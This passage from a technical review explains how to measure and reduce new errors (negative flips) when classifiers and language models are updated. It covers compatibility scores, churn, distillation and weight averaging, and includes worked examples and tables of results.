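The accuracies of the two models, $a_1$ and $a_2$, limit how low $C$ can go. The new model is wrong on a share $1-a_2$ of all cases. At worst, all of these are cases the old model got right, which leaves a share of $a_1-(1-a_2)$ that both get right. Dividing by $a_1$ gives

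$$C\ \ge\ \frac{a_1+a_2-1}{a_1}$$

When an update raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, $C$ can take any value from the lower bound, $0.65/0.80=0.8125$, to 1. If the two models' errors were independent, $C$ would equal the new model's accuracy, 0.85.

For the hospital update, the bound is $0.93/0.95$, or about 0.979. The doctor's 20 new errors are this worst case, so the update still scores 0.979 even though it gets wrong a fifth of the predictions she relied on. An update can therefore score highly when its new errors fall mostly on one group.

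### Penalising new errors

Ordinary log loss takes no account of the old model. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty that they call dissonance:

$$L_c=L+\lambda D$$

They tried three versions of $D$. In the formulas below, $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $L(h_1,h_2)$ is the log loss with the old model's probability in place of the label, as in distillation.

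| Version | Formula for one example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New-error | $\mathbb{1}[h_1(x)=y]\cdot L(y,h_2)$ | penalises errors where the old model was right |
| Imitation | $L(h_1,h_2)$ | pulls every prediction towards the old one |
| Strict imitation | $\mathbb{1}[h_1(x)=y]\cdot L(h_1,h_2)$ | pulls predictions towards the old one where it was right |

The new-error version gave the best trade-off on all three datasets tested. Distillation normally copies a model that is more accurate and has reasonable confidence scores, but here the old model is the weaker one, so plain imitation pulls the new model towards old mistakes. Strict imitation avoids this but still copies the old model's confidence. If the old model gave a probability of 0.55 to a correct "yes", the strict imitation term is lowest when the new model also gives 0.55, while the new-error term is lowest at 1.

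The new-error term is simpler than it looks, because it only changes the weights of the training examples:

$$L_c=\bigl(1+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[h_1(x)=y]\bigr)\,L(y,h_2)$$

Examples that the old model got right count $1+\lambda$ times, and the others count once. If the old model was right on 80% of the training examples and $\lambda=1$, the examples it got wrong, which the update was meant to fix, fall from 20% of the total weight to 11%.

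Suppose ten training examples look identical to the model. Six have the label "yes" and four have "no", and the old model answered "no" to all ten. Ordinary log loss is lowest when the new model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, so the new model answers "yes", which fixes six errors and creates four. With $\lambda=1$ the four "no" examples count double, and the loss is lowest at a probability of $6/(6+8)=0.43$, so the new model still answers "no" and keeps all six old errors.

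More generally, a model that is free to choose the best probability for such a group will change its answer only if the old model was wrong on more than a share

$$\frac{1+\lambda}{2+\lambda}$$

of the group. This is half for $\lambda=0$, two thirds for $\lambda=1$ and 80% for $\lambda=3$. Increasing $\lambda$ thus demands more evidence before the new model gives up an old answer.

The penalty also works only if the old model got some of the training examples wrong. A large network can classify all of its own training data correctly, in which case every example has the same weight and the penalty has no effect.

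### A game in which the errors move

Testing how people respond to updates is difficult in real workplaces, because experts differ in skill and researchers cannot control a deployed model's errors. Bansal and colleagues built CAJA, a web game set on an assembly line, to avoid both problems. An AI called Marvin labels box-like objects as defective or not. Players see features such as colour, shape and size, and can either accept Marvin's label or choose "compute", which stands for doing the work themselves and always gives the right answer. The true labels are random, so players cannot get better at spotting defects. The only thing they can learn is when Marvin is wrong, for example on every object that is both blue and square.

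Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would earn $0.8\times4-0.2\times16=0$ cents per object on average. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents.

The players were workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each labelled 150 objects, and at the 75th Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The researchers divided the players into three groups:

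- For one group, the rule that described Marvin's errors stayed the same.
- For the compatible group, the rule went from two features to three without adding errors, for example from blue squares to small blue squares.
- For the incompatible group, the rule also went from two features to three, but it now covered some objects that Marvin used to get right.

Teams scored lower with the incompatible update than with no update, because players had to learn a new rule. Compatible updates raised scores, and players in the group with the unchanged rule had nothing to relearn. The new rule had three features in both of the other groups, so its length cannot explain the difference between those two groups.

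The bound on $C$ shows how much a player could lose. In the worst case, the new Marvin's errors, which make up 15% of the objects, all fall on objects where the player has learned to trust it. A player who keeps accepting the same 80% of objects is then right on 65% and wrong on 15%, and earns $0.65\times4-0.15\times16=0.2$ cents per object. Accepting everything would earn 1 cent, so the player would do better to ignore what they had learned. The harm depends heavily on the payoffs. If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, the same player would still earn 2 cents per object.

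Bansal and colleagues chose the large penalty to imitate high-stakes work, but the game differs from hospital work in other ways. A doctor may have the expertise to recognise an implausible prediction, which players lack. But players learn the result of each decision at once, while a doctor may wait weeks. The experiment is good evidence that an accuracy gain can make a team perform worse, but it does not measure how often this happens at work or how large the loss is.

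More recent research suggests that people are slow to suspect an update. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had participants correct a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the program searched a set of agents trained in advance and picked the one that best matched the corrections so far. The new agent could be better or worse than the old one, and the researchers told participants so.

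One group only received a notice of the update. The others saw the old and new agents side by side, either on the same board, on a random board, or on the board where their scores differed most. Participants tended to assume that their feedback had helped. Showing them the board with the largest difference significantly improved their ability to tell whether it had, and the researchers expected this to matter most when the agent had become worse. The nearest equivalent for a classifier would be to show users some cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

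Solomon and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that users often keep trusting a model after an update has reduced its performance. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which studies repeated use of AI, not model updates, similarly describes how people who have seen a system do well may carry high expectations into a quite different task.

### Updates on recidivism, credit and mortality data

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They used three tasks: predicting whether a convict will reoffend, a borrower will fail to repay, or a patient will die in hospital. For each task they trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using log loss alone, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

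| Model | Task | AUROC, old | AUROC, new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Recidivism | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Small neural network | Recidivism | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Small neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Small neural network | Mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

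The new model ranked cases better every time. But when predicting mortality, the new logistic regression got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right.

By the bound above, the score of $C = 0.40$ is possible only if $0.6a_1+a_2\le1$, so the two models cannot both be more than 62.5% accurate. The task uses MIMIC-III, where predicting survival for every admission would be right about 88% of the time. Unlike AUROC, $C$ depends on the threshold that separates "yes" from "no", so the low score may reflect that threshold as much as what the models learned.

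The researchers then retrained the new models with dissonance and varied $\lambda$. Compatibility at first rose with little loss of AUROC, but further gains reduced AUROC much more. This suggests that developers can often avoid some new errors with little loss of performance, though avoiding all of them would reduce it much more. Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) recommends plotting this tradeoff before choosing an update. The company's open-source Backward Compatibility ML library, listed with *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, provides suitable loss functions and diagrams that compare two models' errors.

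The first model is deliberately weak, with only 200 training examples, and the updated model is trained on 25 times as much data. Few deployed models start so poorly or improve so much at once. When both models are more accurate, the bound on $C$ is higher and fewer new errors are possible. The table therefore shows that retraining can produce a very incompatible model, but it is a poor guide to the score of a typical update.

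A developer could also release the updated model as it is and teach users what has changed. Bansal and colleagues consider this a useful addition to compatible training but doubt that it can replace it. Updates may come too often for busy experts to relearn the model each time, and the changes may be too many or too irregular to summarise. Showing the model's confidence could also help users decide when to trust it, if that confidence is well calibrated.

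### Fitting the update to one user

Global compatibility protects every answer the old model got right, including those that a given user never sees. Imagine a doctor who mostly examines moles on faces. If an update raises a skin-cancer model's accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% on faces, the doctor is worse off. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, use this example to argue for giving more weight to the kinds of case each user meets. Their objective is

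$$(1-\lambda)\,(w_1G+w_2H)+\lambda\,(w_3G^{+}+w_4H^{+})$$

$G$ is the loss on all training examples and $H$ is the loss on the examples from one user's history. $G^{+}$ and $H^{+}$ are the same losses restricted to examples the old model got right. With $w_1=w_3=1$ and the other two weights at zero, this is the method of Bansal and colleagues with $\lambda$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 here has the same effect as $\lambda=1$ in their formula.

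Martinez and colleagues compared this baseline with eight other combinations of zeros and ones, and used validation data to pick the best for each user. They measured the area under the curve that plots a model's predictive performance against its compatibility. In one test, they predicted whether each of ten students in an online tutoring system would answer a question correctly at the first attempt. They report an average gain of 22.7% over the baseline, but one student's gain of 307% accounted for much of it. The median gain was just under 10%, and the results for three students were slightly worse than with the baseline.

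The more a student's history differed from the rest of the data, the more that student tended to gain (a correlation of 0.62), as one would expect, since a user whose cases resemble everyone else's needs no special treatment. Personalising to groups defined by a single attribute, such as race in the recidivism data, brought smaller gains. Martinez and colleagues shuffled each student's answers before splitting them into training and test sets, because the method needs a user's future cases to resemble past ones. In practice students progress to new material, so the real gains could be smaller. The developer must also maintain a separate model for each user.

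### New errors from chance and from bad labels

Updating a classifier can cause new errors even when the training data stay the same. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, trained pairs of logistic regressions on the same 6,000 FICO credit records, changing only the random seed. Both models averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the compatibility score was 94.5%, meaning that the second model got wrong about one in 18 of the cases the first had got right.

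The models had low confidence on most of these cases, but not all, and users are especially likely to rely on a confident answer. The affected cases differed from one pair of models to the next, and across many pairs they added up to about 800 of the 1,973 test cases, or 40.5%.

Srivastava and colleagues use a second measure alongside $C$, the backward error compatibility score (BEC), which is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made:

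$$\text{BEC}=\frac{\text{number of cases both models get wrong}}{\text{number of cases the new model gets wrong}}$$

BEC is useful when the new model is very accurate. In the hospital example, $C$ is 0.979, but BEC is 0 because every remaining error is new to the doctor. The reported BEC for the credit models is 78.3%. This does not quite fit the other reported figures, since two models with 70.5% accuracy and a $C$ of 94.5% should have a BEC of about 87%. By either figure, a noticeable share of the errors was new.

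Updating a model with a larger but less carefully labelled training set can make it less accurate on some kinds of input. In one test the old model learned from 400 film reviews and the new one from 1,600, with some of the labels on comedy reviews flipped. When the researchers flipped between 40% and 47% of the comedy labels, the new model was more accurate than the old on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on comedies. A developer who checked accuracy only by class would have missed the drop on comedies. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the reviews that only the old model got right, compared with 20% when no labels were flipped.

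New errors can also upset other software that relies on a model. Srivastava and colleagues simulated a fraud check that looks for fake company names such as "Nlke" on receipts, using a model that reads individual characters. The old model was 64% accurate. The new one had five times as much training data and reached 77%, although 25% of the labels for certain easily confused characters were wrong. On the digit 0, accuracy fell from 89% to 10%. If character errors are independent, the chance of misreading a word with characters $c_1,\dots,c_n$ is

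$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\text{accuracy}(c_i)$$

For "Nlke", that chance rose from 55% to 86%, so the fraud check became much less reliable after an update that raised overall accuracy by 13 points.

The researchers also tested the new-error penalty on photographs in which some cars were labelled "truck" and some trucks were labelled "car". Here the penalty improved accuracy as well as compatibility, probably because the old model was trained on clean data. When the old model correctly classifies a car that is labelled "truck", its prediction does not match the label, so the penalty gives that example no extra weight. This partly filters out bad labels. Accuracy on cars and trucks still often stayed below the overall figure and did not reach that of a model trained on clean labels.

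Srivastava and colleagues started the new model from the old model's weights in all their tests with added data, because this consistently improved both accuracy and compatibility. They add that new errors on a test set do not always matter in use, since the affected cases may rarely occur.

### Churn counts every changed prediction

Older research tries to limit churn, the share of answers that an update changes. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) point out that an ideal update would only turn wrong answers into right ones, but real updates also produce extra gains and losses that cancel out. They call these extra changes unnecessary churn, which annoys users and makes it harder and more expensive to tell whether a new model is better. To reduce it, they pull the new classifier towards the previous one during training.

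For a yes-or-no model, churn is the sum of the new errors, $N$, and the fixed errors, $F$, as shares of all cases. The gain in accuracy is $a_2-a_1=F-N$, so

$$\text{churn}=F+N=(a_2-a_1)+2N$$

An update from 80% to 85% accuracy must change at least 5% of the answers. At the worst compatibility score of 0.8125, new errors ($N$) make up 15% of the answers and churn is 35%. A limit on churn restricts corrected errors as well as new ones. A limit of 3% would rule out any gain of five points, even from an update with no new errors.

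Churn is still the more useful measure for some purposes. It needs no labels, and it predicts some of the cost of a launch, because developers often pay people to judge the cases on which two versions disagree. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, give this as a main reason for reducing it. They write the task as a constraint, in the same form as the rate constraints of Cotter and colleagues, but replace the count of changed answers with a smooth distance $d$ between the two models' probabilities:

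$$\min_{h_2}\; L(h_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{average of } d(h_1,h_2)\le\varepsilon$$

They prove that, for log loss and the matching distance, the best solution is a blend of the true probabilities and the old model's. Distillation has the same solution. It trains the new model on blended labels,

$$\alpha y+(1-\alpha)\,h_1(x)$$

so if $\alpha=0.6$ and the old model gave 0.3 to a case whose label is 1, the new target is 0.72. Tuning $\alpha$ until churn is low enough therefore does the work of the constraint, without any multipliers to update.

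In the main tests, the old model was trained on 1,000 examples and the new one on those plus 1,000 more. The table gives the lowest churn each method reached while being at least as accurate as a model retrained from scratch, averaged over 100 runs. The anchor method, which is the 2016 approach, uses the old model's probabilities only where the old model agreed with the label.

| Dataset | Retraining from scratch | Anchor | Distillation |
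|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 6.3% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| Electricity | 18.2% | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 18.5% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 52.0% | 45.8% | 29.1% |

Jiang and colleagues used the test results to pick each method's best setting, which slightly favours tuned methods over plain retraining. Distillation's advantage over anchor is too large for this to explain.

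Imitating the old model everywhere worked best in these tests, whereas for Bansal and colleagues it did worse than penalising new errors. One reason is that the goals differ, since copying an old mistake lowers churn but does not improve the compatibility score. Another is probably the quality of the old model, which had half as much training data as the new one in these tests but only one twenty-fifth as much in Bansal and colleagues' tests. When Jiang and colleagues cut the first training set to 100 examples, distillation won less often on tabular data (52% of cases, down from 84%) and on handwritten characters and similar images (48%, down from 84%). But it won more often on photographs of faces (96%, up from 79%), so a weak first model does not always make imitation a bad choice.

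*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats new errors, which research on larger models calls negative flips, as the part of churn that matters most, because they disrupt users' work more than other changed predictions. It also warns that distillation can reduce churn further only by limiting how well the new model performs.

Before collecting new data, developers can partly predict which answers an update will change. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) found that equally accurate models often disagreed on most of the cases whose predictions changed after an update to the data. A team could therefore train several good models at the outset, mark the cases on which the models disagree, and warn users that those answers may change.

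## Updating vision and language models without losing correct answers

Updates to image and language models also cause negative flips, and the usual measure of them is the negative flip rate (NFR). Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define it as a share of all test cases:

$$\text{NFR}=\frac{\text{number of cases the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong}}{\text{number of all cases}}$$

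Some later papers use the same name for a different quantity. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of cases the old model got right, so its rate equals one minus the compatibility score. Multiplying that rate by the old model's accuracy gives the NFR above. If the old model is 30% accurate and an update loses a third of the old model's correct answers, the rate is 10% under the first definition and 33% under the second. Unless stated otherwise, the rates below are shares of all cases.

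A small gain in accuracy can hide many flips. In *MUSCLE*, a paper from Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two generations of the Llama language model for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy rose from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2, but the NFR was 10.27%, meaning that this share of all questions went from right to wrong. The update therefore lost 14% of the old model's correct answers. It must also have corrected the answers to 10.44% of all questions, so more than a fifth switched between right and wrong for a net gain of 0.17 points.

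Chance alone can cause flips, as with the logistic regressions on credit records. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies an NFR of about 5.2%. For language tasks whose output is a structure instead of a single label, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports an NFR of at least 1.55% from small changes such as a new random seed.

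Because the NFR can never exceed the new model's error rate, a more accurate model tends to have fewer flips whatever the training method. To separate the two effects, Yan and colleagues divide the NFR by the rate they would expect if the two models' errors were independent:

$$\text{relative NFR}=\frac{\text{NFR}}{a_1\,(1-a_2)}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the old and new accuracies. For the Llama update it is 52%.

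### Focal distillation

The simplest remedy, Bansal and colleagues' new-error penalty, gives extra weight to training examples that the old model got right. Yan and colleagues tried it on ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, trained twice on ImageNet. It lowered the NFR only from 6.44% to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, it raised the NFR from 7.77% to 11.07%. They found it hard to choose a weight large enough to matter but small enough that the network did not memorise those examples.

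Their own method, focal distillation, pulls the new model's outputs towards the old model's, and pulls harder where the old model was right. It adds this penalty to the usual loss:

$$\sum_i\bigl[\alpha+\beta\,\mathbb{1}[h_1(x_i)=y_i]\bigr]\;\tfrac12\lVert z_2(x_i)-z_1(x_i)\rVert^2$$

Here $z_1(x_i)$ and $z_2(x_i)$ are the raw scores that the old and new models give to every class for example $x_i$. The weight $\alpha$ applies to all examples, and $\beta$ is the extra weight for those the old model got right. With $\beta=0$ this is ordinary distillation. The results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet depend heavily on both weights:

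| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | New model's error | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

Copying the old model only where it was right ($\alpha=0$) worked worse than copying it everywhere. Yan and colleagues suggest that the new model needs all the examples to learn how the old one behaves. The best setting weighted the examples the old model got right six times as heavily as the rest. It removed almost two thirds of the flips, while error rose by 0.18 points.

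The trade-off is less favourable when the new model is larger. An update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 reduced error from 30.24% to 25.85%, with an NFR of 4.89%. A version of focal distillation that compares probabilities cut the NFR to 2.90%, but its error was about half a percentage point higher than the plain update's. The simple reweighting, which had failed on iNaturalist, lowered both error, to 24.41%, and NFR, to 3.78%.

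### From a limit to a penalty in language classifiers

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) start with the problem of minimising the loss while keeping the negative flip rate (NFR) at or below a constant. As a surrogate for the NFR, they use the distance between the old and new models' output probabilities. They then turn the constraint into a penalty with a fixed weight, which amounts to distillation from the old model and no longer sets a particular limit. They apply this penalty only to training examples that the old model got right and the new model currently gets wrong.

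They tested this on an update from BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, to BERT-large, with 340 million. Over seven classification tasks, distillation cut the average NFR from 4.57% to 2.91% and raised average accuracy from 86.1% to 87.3%. Most of the drop in NFR came from the two tasks with the smallest test sets, of about 300 and 400 examples. On the other five, the average NFR fell only from 2.76% to 2.50%. When the new model was instead another BERT-base with a different random seed, distillation increased the NFR on one of the largest tasks from 3.56% to 4.32%.

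The researchers also built sets of 500 sentence pairs, each set testing one linguistic skill, such as recognising that an active and a passive sentence mean the same thing. Models tended to pass or fail nearly all the pairs in a set. In one active–passive set, the old model got almost every pair right, but the new one lost the correct answer on 90% of them. Distillation reduced that figure to 0.7%, but on a different set it increased the figure from 12.5% to 99.9%. An average NFR of a few per cent can therefore include the complete loss of a skill that some users depend on.

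### Protecting old classes when new ones arrive

Flips are especially common when an update adds classes, because images that the old model classified correctly can now be given more wrong labels. An image flips easily when its margin, the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class, is small. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this margin.

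During training they add a constant $k>0$ to the scores of all new classes:

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_y+\Delta_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+\Delta_j}},\qquad \Delta_j=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }j\text{ is an old class}\\ k&\text{if }j\text{ is a new class}\end{cases}$$

Suppose there is one old class and one new class, and $k=1$. If an image of the old class scores 2 for its own class and 1 for the new one, the model would normally give the right answer a probability of 73%. Adding the constant to the new class's score makes the two scores equal, so the probability falls to 50% and training keeps widening the gap between the original scores. For images of the new class, the constant raises the score of the right answer, so training widens the gap less. The constant is removed when the model is used, which leaves old classes with wide margins and new classes with narrow ones.

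To improve results on the new classes, the method also distils from both the old model and a separate model trained on all classes in the usual way. The next table compares the method with focal distillation and ELODI, an earlier method that distils an ensemble into a single network. All use ResNet-18, and the NFR covers only the old classes.

| Method | CIFAR-100: error, old classes | CIFAR-100: error, all classes | CIFAR-100: NFR | ImageNet: error, old classes | ImageNet: error, all classes | ImageNet: NFR |
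|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.40% | 39.12% | 14.04% | 28.40% | 32.88% | 9.15% |
| Focal distillation | 39.44% | 38.79% | 11.94% | 27.73% | 32.69% | 8.09% |
| ELODI | 37.98% | 38.45% | 10.56% | 27.28% | 32.13% | 7.61% |
| Margin preserving | 34.32% | 38.55% | 9.26% | 24.68% | 32.76% | 6.09% |

Margin preserving training had the fewest flips, with almost the same overall error as ordinary training. But its error on the old classes was about six points lower on CIFAR-100 and nearly four points lower on ImageNet, so its error on the new classes must have been higher. That makes it a poor choice if the update was meant to recognise the new classes.

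### Ensembles and averaged weights

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, which cancels out many of their individual errors. It can reduce flips even if none of its members was trained using the old model. When Yan and colleagues used 16 copies of ResNet-18 as the old system and another 16 as the new one, the NFR was 1.70%, lower than with focal distillation, and error was also lower. However, this requires running 16 networks on every image.

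For language classifiers, Xie and colleagues combined the predictions of five new models by voting. When only the random seed changed, this ensemble cut the average negative flip rate (NFR) from 4.31% to 1.90%, while distillation cut it to 2.99%. For the update to BERT-large, distillation had the lower average NFR (2.91% against 3.63%), but only because of the smallest task. The ensemble was slightly better on the other six.

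They also found a way to get some of the benefit from a single model. They trained 20 models, measured how many flips each would cause as a replacement for the other 19, and kept the one with the fewest. On one task, this reduced the NFR for a change of seed from 4.30% to 2.79%, with no extra computation when the model is used.

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, average the weights of the old and new models instead of their predictions:

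$$w=\alpha\,w_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{new}}$$

They train the new model on the old and new data together, starting from the old model's weights. They then try several values of $\alpha$ and keep one that reduces flips without losing the accuracy gain. They can change $\alpha$ later, for instance after users complain, without retraining.

Averaging the old and new weights worked when training started from the old weights, because the new model stayed close enough to them. A model trained from the general pretrained network ended up three times as far from the old weights, and models on the line between the two had low accuracy.

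The tests used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to classify requests to a voice assistant (MASSIVE), banking questions (Banking77) and news articles (AG News). Each cell gives accuracy, then NFR, after an update that added training examples.

| Dataset | Trained afresh | Distillation | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | 83.4%, 3.3% | 83.5%, 1.5% | 83.4%, 1.4% |
| Banking77 | 86.2%, 3.0% | 85.8%, 1.5% | 85.5%, 0.8% |
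| AG News | 88.0%, 3.4% | 87.9%, 1.7% | 88.0%, 1.5% |

Averaging matched or beat distillation, although it may have lowered accuracy on Banking77. Replacing the single new model with the average of 16 new models lowered the NFR on MASSIVE further, to 0.7%. When the update added classes, averaging still more than halved the flips on MASSIVE but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and it brought no improvement on AG News (3.6% against 3.5%). The training sets had at most 1,500 examples, and Schumann and colleagues left text generation to future work.

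Weight averaging requires two models with the same architecture. The method in *Beyond Learning* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), which copies selected layers from one version of a language model into another, has the same requirement. The researchers tested it on only 50 maths questions and reported total accuracy, which does not show whether the model kept individual correct answers.

### Compatible updates for generative models

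Teams often adapt a language model to their own task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, without changing the base model. When the base model changes, the team has to train a new adapter. The method in *MUSCLE* adds a further round of training to make the new adapter compatible with the old system.

This compatibility adapter starts as a copy of the new one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so training compares its prediction for each token with the token in the training text. If the adapter's top choice is right, training pulls its probabilities towards those of the new model. If it is wrong, training pulls them towards the old model's:

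$$\text{loss for one token}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p)&\text{if the top choice is right}\\ \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p)&\text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the adapter's probability for each possible next token, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

The table shows updates of Llama and of Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

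| Task and update | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, compatible update | NFR, ordinary update | NFR, compatible update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Llama 1 to 2 | 72.91% | 79.53% | 10.27% | 6.10% |
| HellaSwag, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 78.02% | 77.86% | 3.09% | 3.33% |
| GSM8K, Llama 1 to 2 | 33.09% | 36.66% | 8.49% | 7.58% |
| GSM8K, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 48.18% | 50.68% | 5.88% | 4.17% |
| GSM8K, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 30.02% | 26.99% | 2.01% | 1.97% |

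The paper's headline claim of a 40% reduction in flips comes from the first row. The compatible model was also 6.6 points more accurate, and a more accurate model has fewer chances to flip. Relative NFR fell from 52% to 41%, a reduction of about a fifth, so roughly half of the headline figure reflects better accuracy. Echterhoff and colleagues think accuracy improved because the adapter combined what the two models had learned.

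The method helped little, or did harm, when the old model was much weaker than the new one. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the maths problems, so it had few correct answers to preserve, and imitating it lowered accuracy by three points. The method also does not cover updates that change the model's token vocabulary, as the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3 did.

The rule for when to copy the old model clearly affected the number of flips. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, copying the old model wherever the adapter was wrong cut flips by 34%, compared with 26% for copying it on every token and 20% for copying it only where the old model had been right.

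### When the answer is free text

The NFR is defined for answers that are either right or wrong. A summary can be better or worse in many ways, so Echterhoff and colleagues score each one with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words it shares with a human-written reference. They count a flip whenever the new model's score is lower than the old one's.

By this measure, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 made 49% of dialogue summaries worse, even though the average score rose slightly. If two models are equally good, about half of the summaries will score lower by chance, so the paper also reports the average size of the drops. The compatible update reduced the share of worse summaries to 41% and made the average drop 1.1 points smaller on a 100-point scale.

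Word overlap can also fall when an update makes the output more accurate. Suppose the reference is "Anna is coming at six", the old model wrote "Anna is coming at seven", and the new one writes "She will be there at six". The score falls from 0.80 to 0.36, so the update counts as a flip even though it corrected the time.

Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users learn to cope with a model's familiar mistakes, so replacing an old mistake with a new one also causes them problems. They propose a second rate that counts every case where the new answer is wrong and different from the old one. For Llama, compatible training reduced this rate too.

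For some free-text tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct. Sheng and Lu run generated code against tests, so two quite different programs can both pass. For maths, they compare only the final answer. They exclude answers cut off by the length limit, since these would count as errors even if the model was about to answer correctly. They also make each model choose its most likely token at every step, so it gives the same answer each time. With random sampling, the same model could be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and a flip might have nothing to do with the update. For this reason, other research they cite recommends sampling each answer repeatedly.

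### Predicting which answers an update will lose

If training cannot prevent every flip, a developer might still detect risky cases during use and send them to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in five updates of open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

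The new model's confidence was the best predictor of flips on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and on code, measuring how differently the two versions rated the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain the flips, so they were not just questions it had got right by luck. The evidence on code is limited because one of the two benchmarks had only 10 to 17 flips per update.

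Sending risky cases back to the old model worked as a proof of concept, but the developer has to keep both versions running. The method also requires the models' internal probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

### Replacing a search component

Many systems search for relevant passages before a language model writes an answer, so changing the search component (the retriever) can cause flips even if the language model stays the same. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, an established word-matching method, with three neural retrievers. They tested each on three collections of questions and counted flips as a share of the questions for which BM25 had found a relevant passage.

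All three replacements for BM25 found relevant passages for more questions overall than it did. But when the system could return only one passage, they failed on 8.6% to 37.5% of the questions where BM25 had succeeded. With ten passages, they lost fewer of these successes. On Natural Questions, a set of 3,452 questions, the replacement E5 raised the number of successes from 1,600 to 2,959, gaining 1,422 and losing 63.

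These rates depend on what counts as success. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one passage. The replacements lost about 2% of BM25's successes when success meant finding at least one relevant passage among the ten, but between 12% and 17% when it meant finding all the relevant passages. The stricter criterion is probably closer to what a language model needs to answer such questions.

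Merging the old and new search results reduced flips without any training. One merging rule gives each passage a score of $1/(60+\text{rank})$ in each list and adds the two scores. For BGE, another of the replacements, this rule cut the lost questions on Natural Questions from 97 to 23, but it also cut the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873. On HotpotQA, alternating between the two lists reduced losses and increased the net gain for all three replacements. Giving the language model both lists in full prevents every loss of this kind, but the model then has up to twice as much text to process.

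### Teaching a model to abstain

When a model is updated to decline questions it cannot answer, it may also decline questions it used to answer correctly, and each of these is a negative flip. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, treats this as a constrained problem in which the model must decline as many unanswerable questions as possible while losing at most a fixed share of its previously correct answers.

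The proposed method does not change the model's weights. A simple classifier uses the scores for the model's first output token to estimate whether a question is answerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above", which is always one of the options. The threshold is the highest one that keeps the loss of correct answers within the limit on a separate set of calibration questions. This veto can replace a correct answer with "none of the above" but not with any other wrong option, and it cannot correct errors on answerable questions.

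Zhang compared the veto with two ways of retraining the same model, which answers questions about images. The test had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions.

| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 54.6% | – | – |
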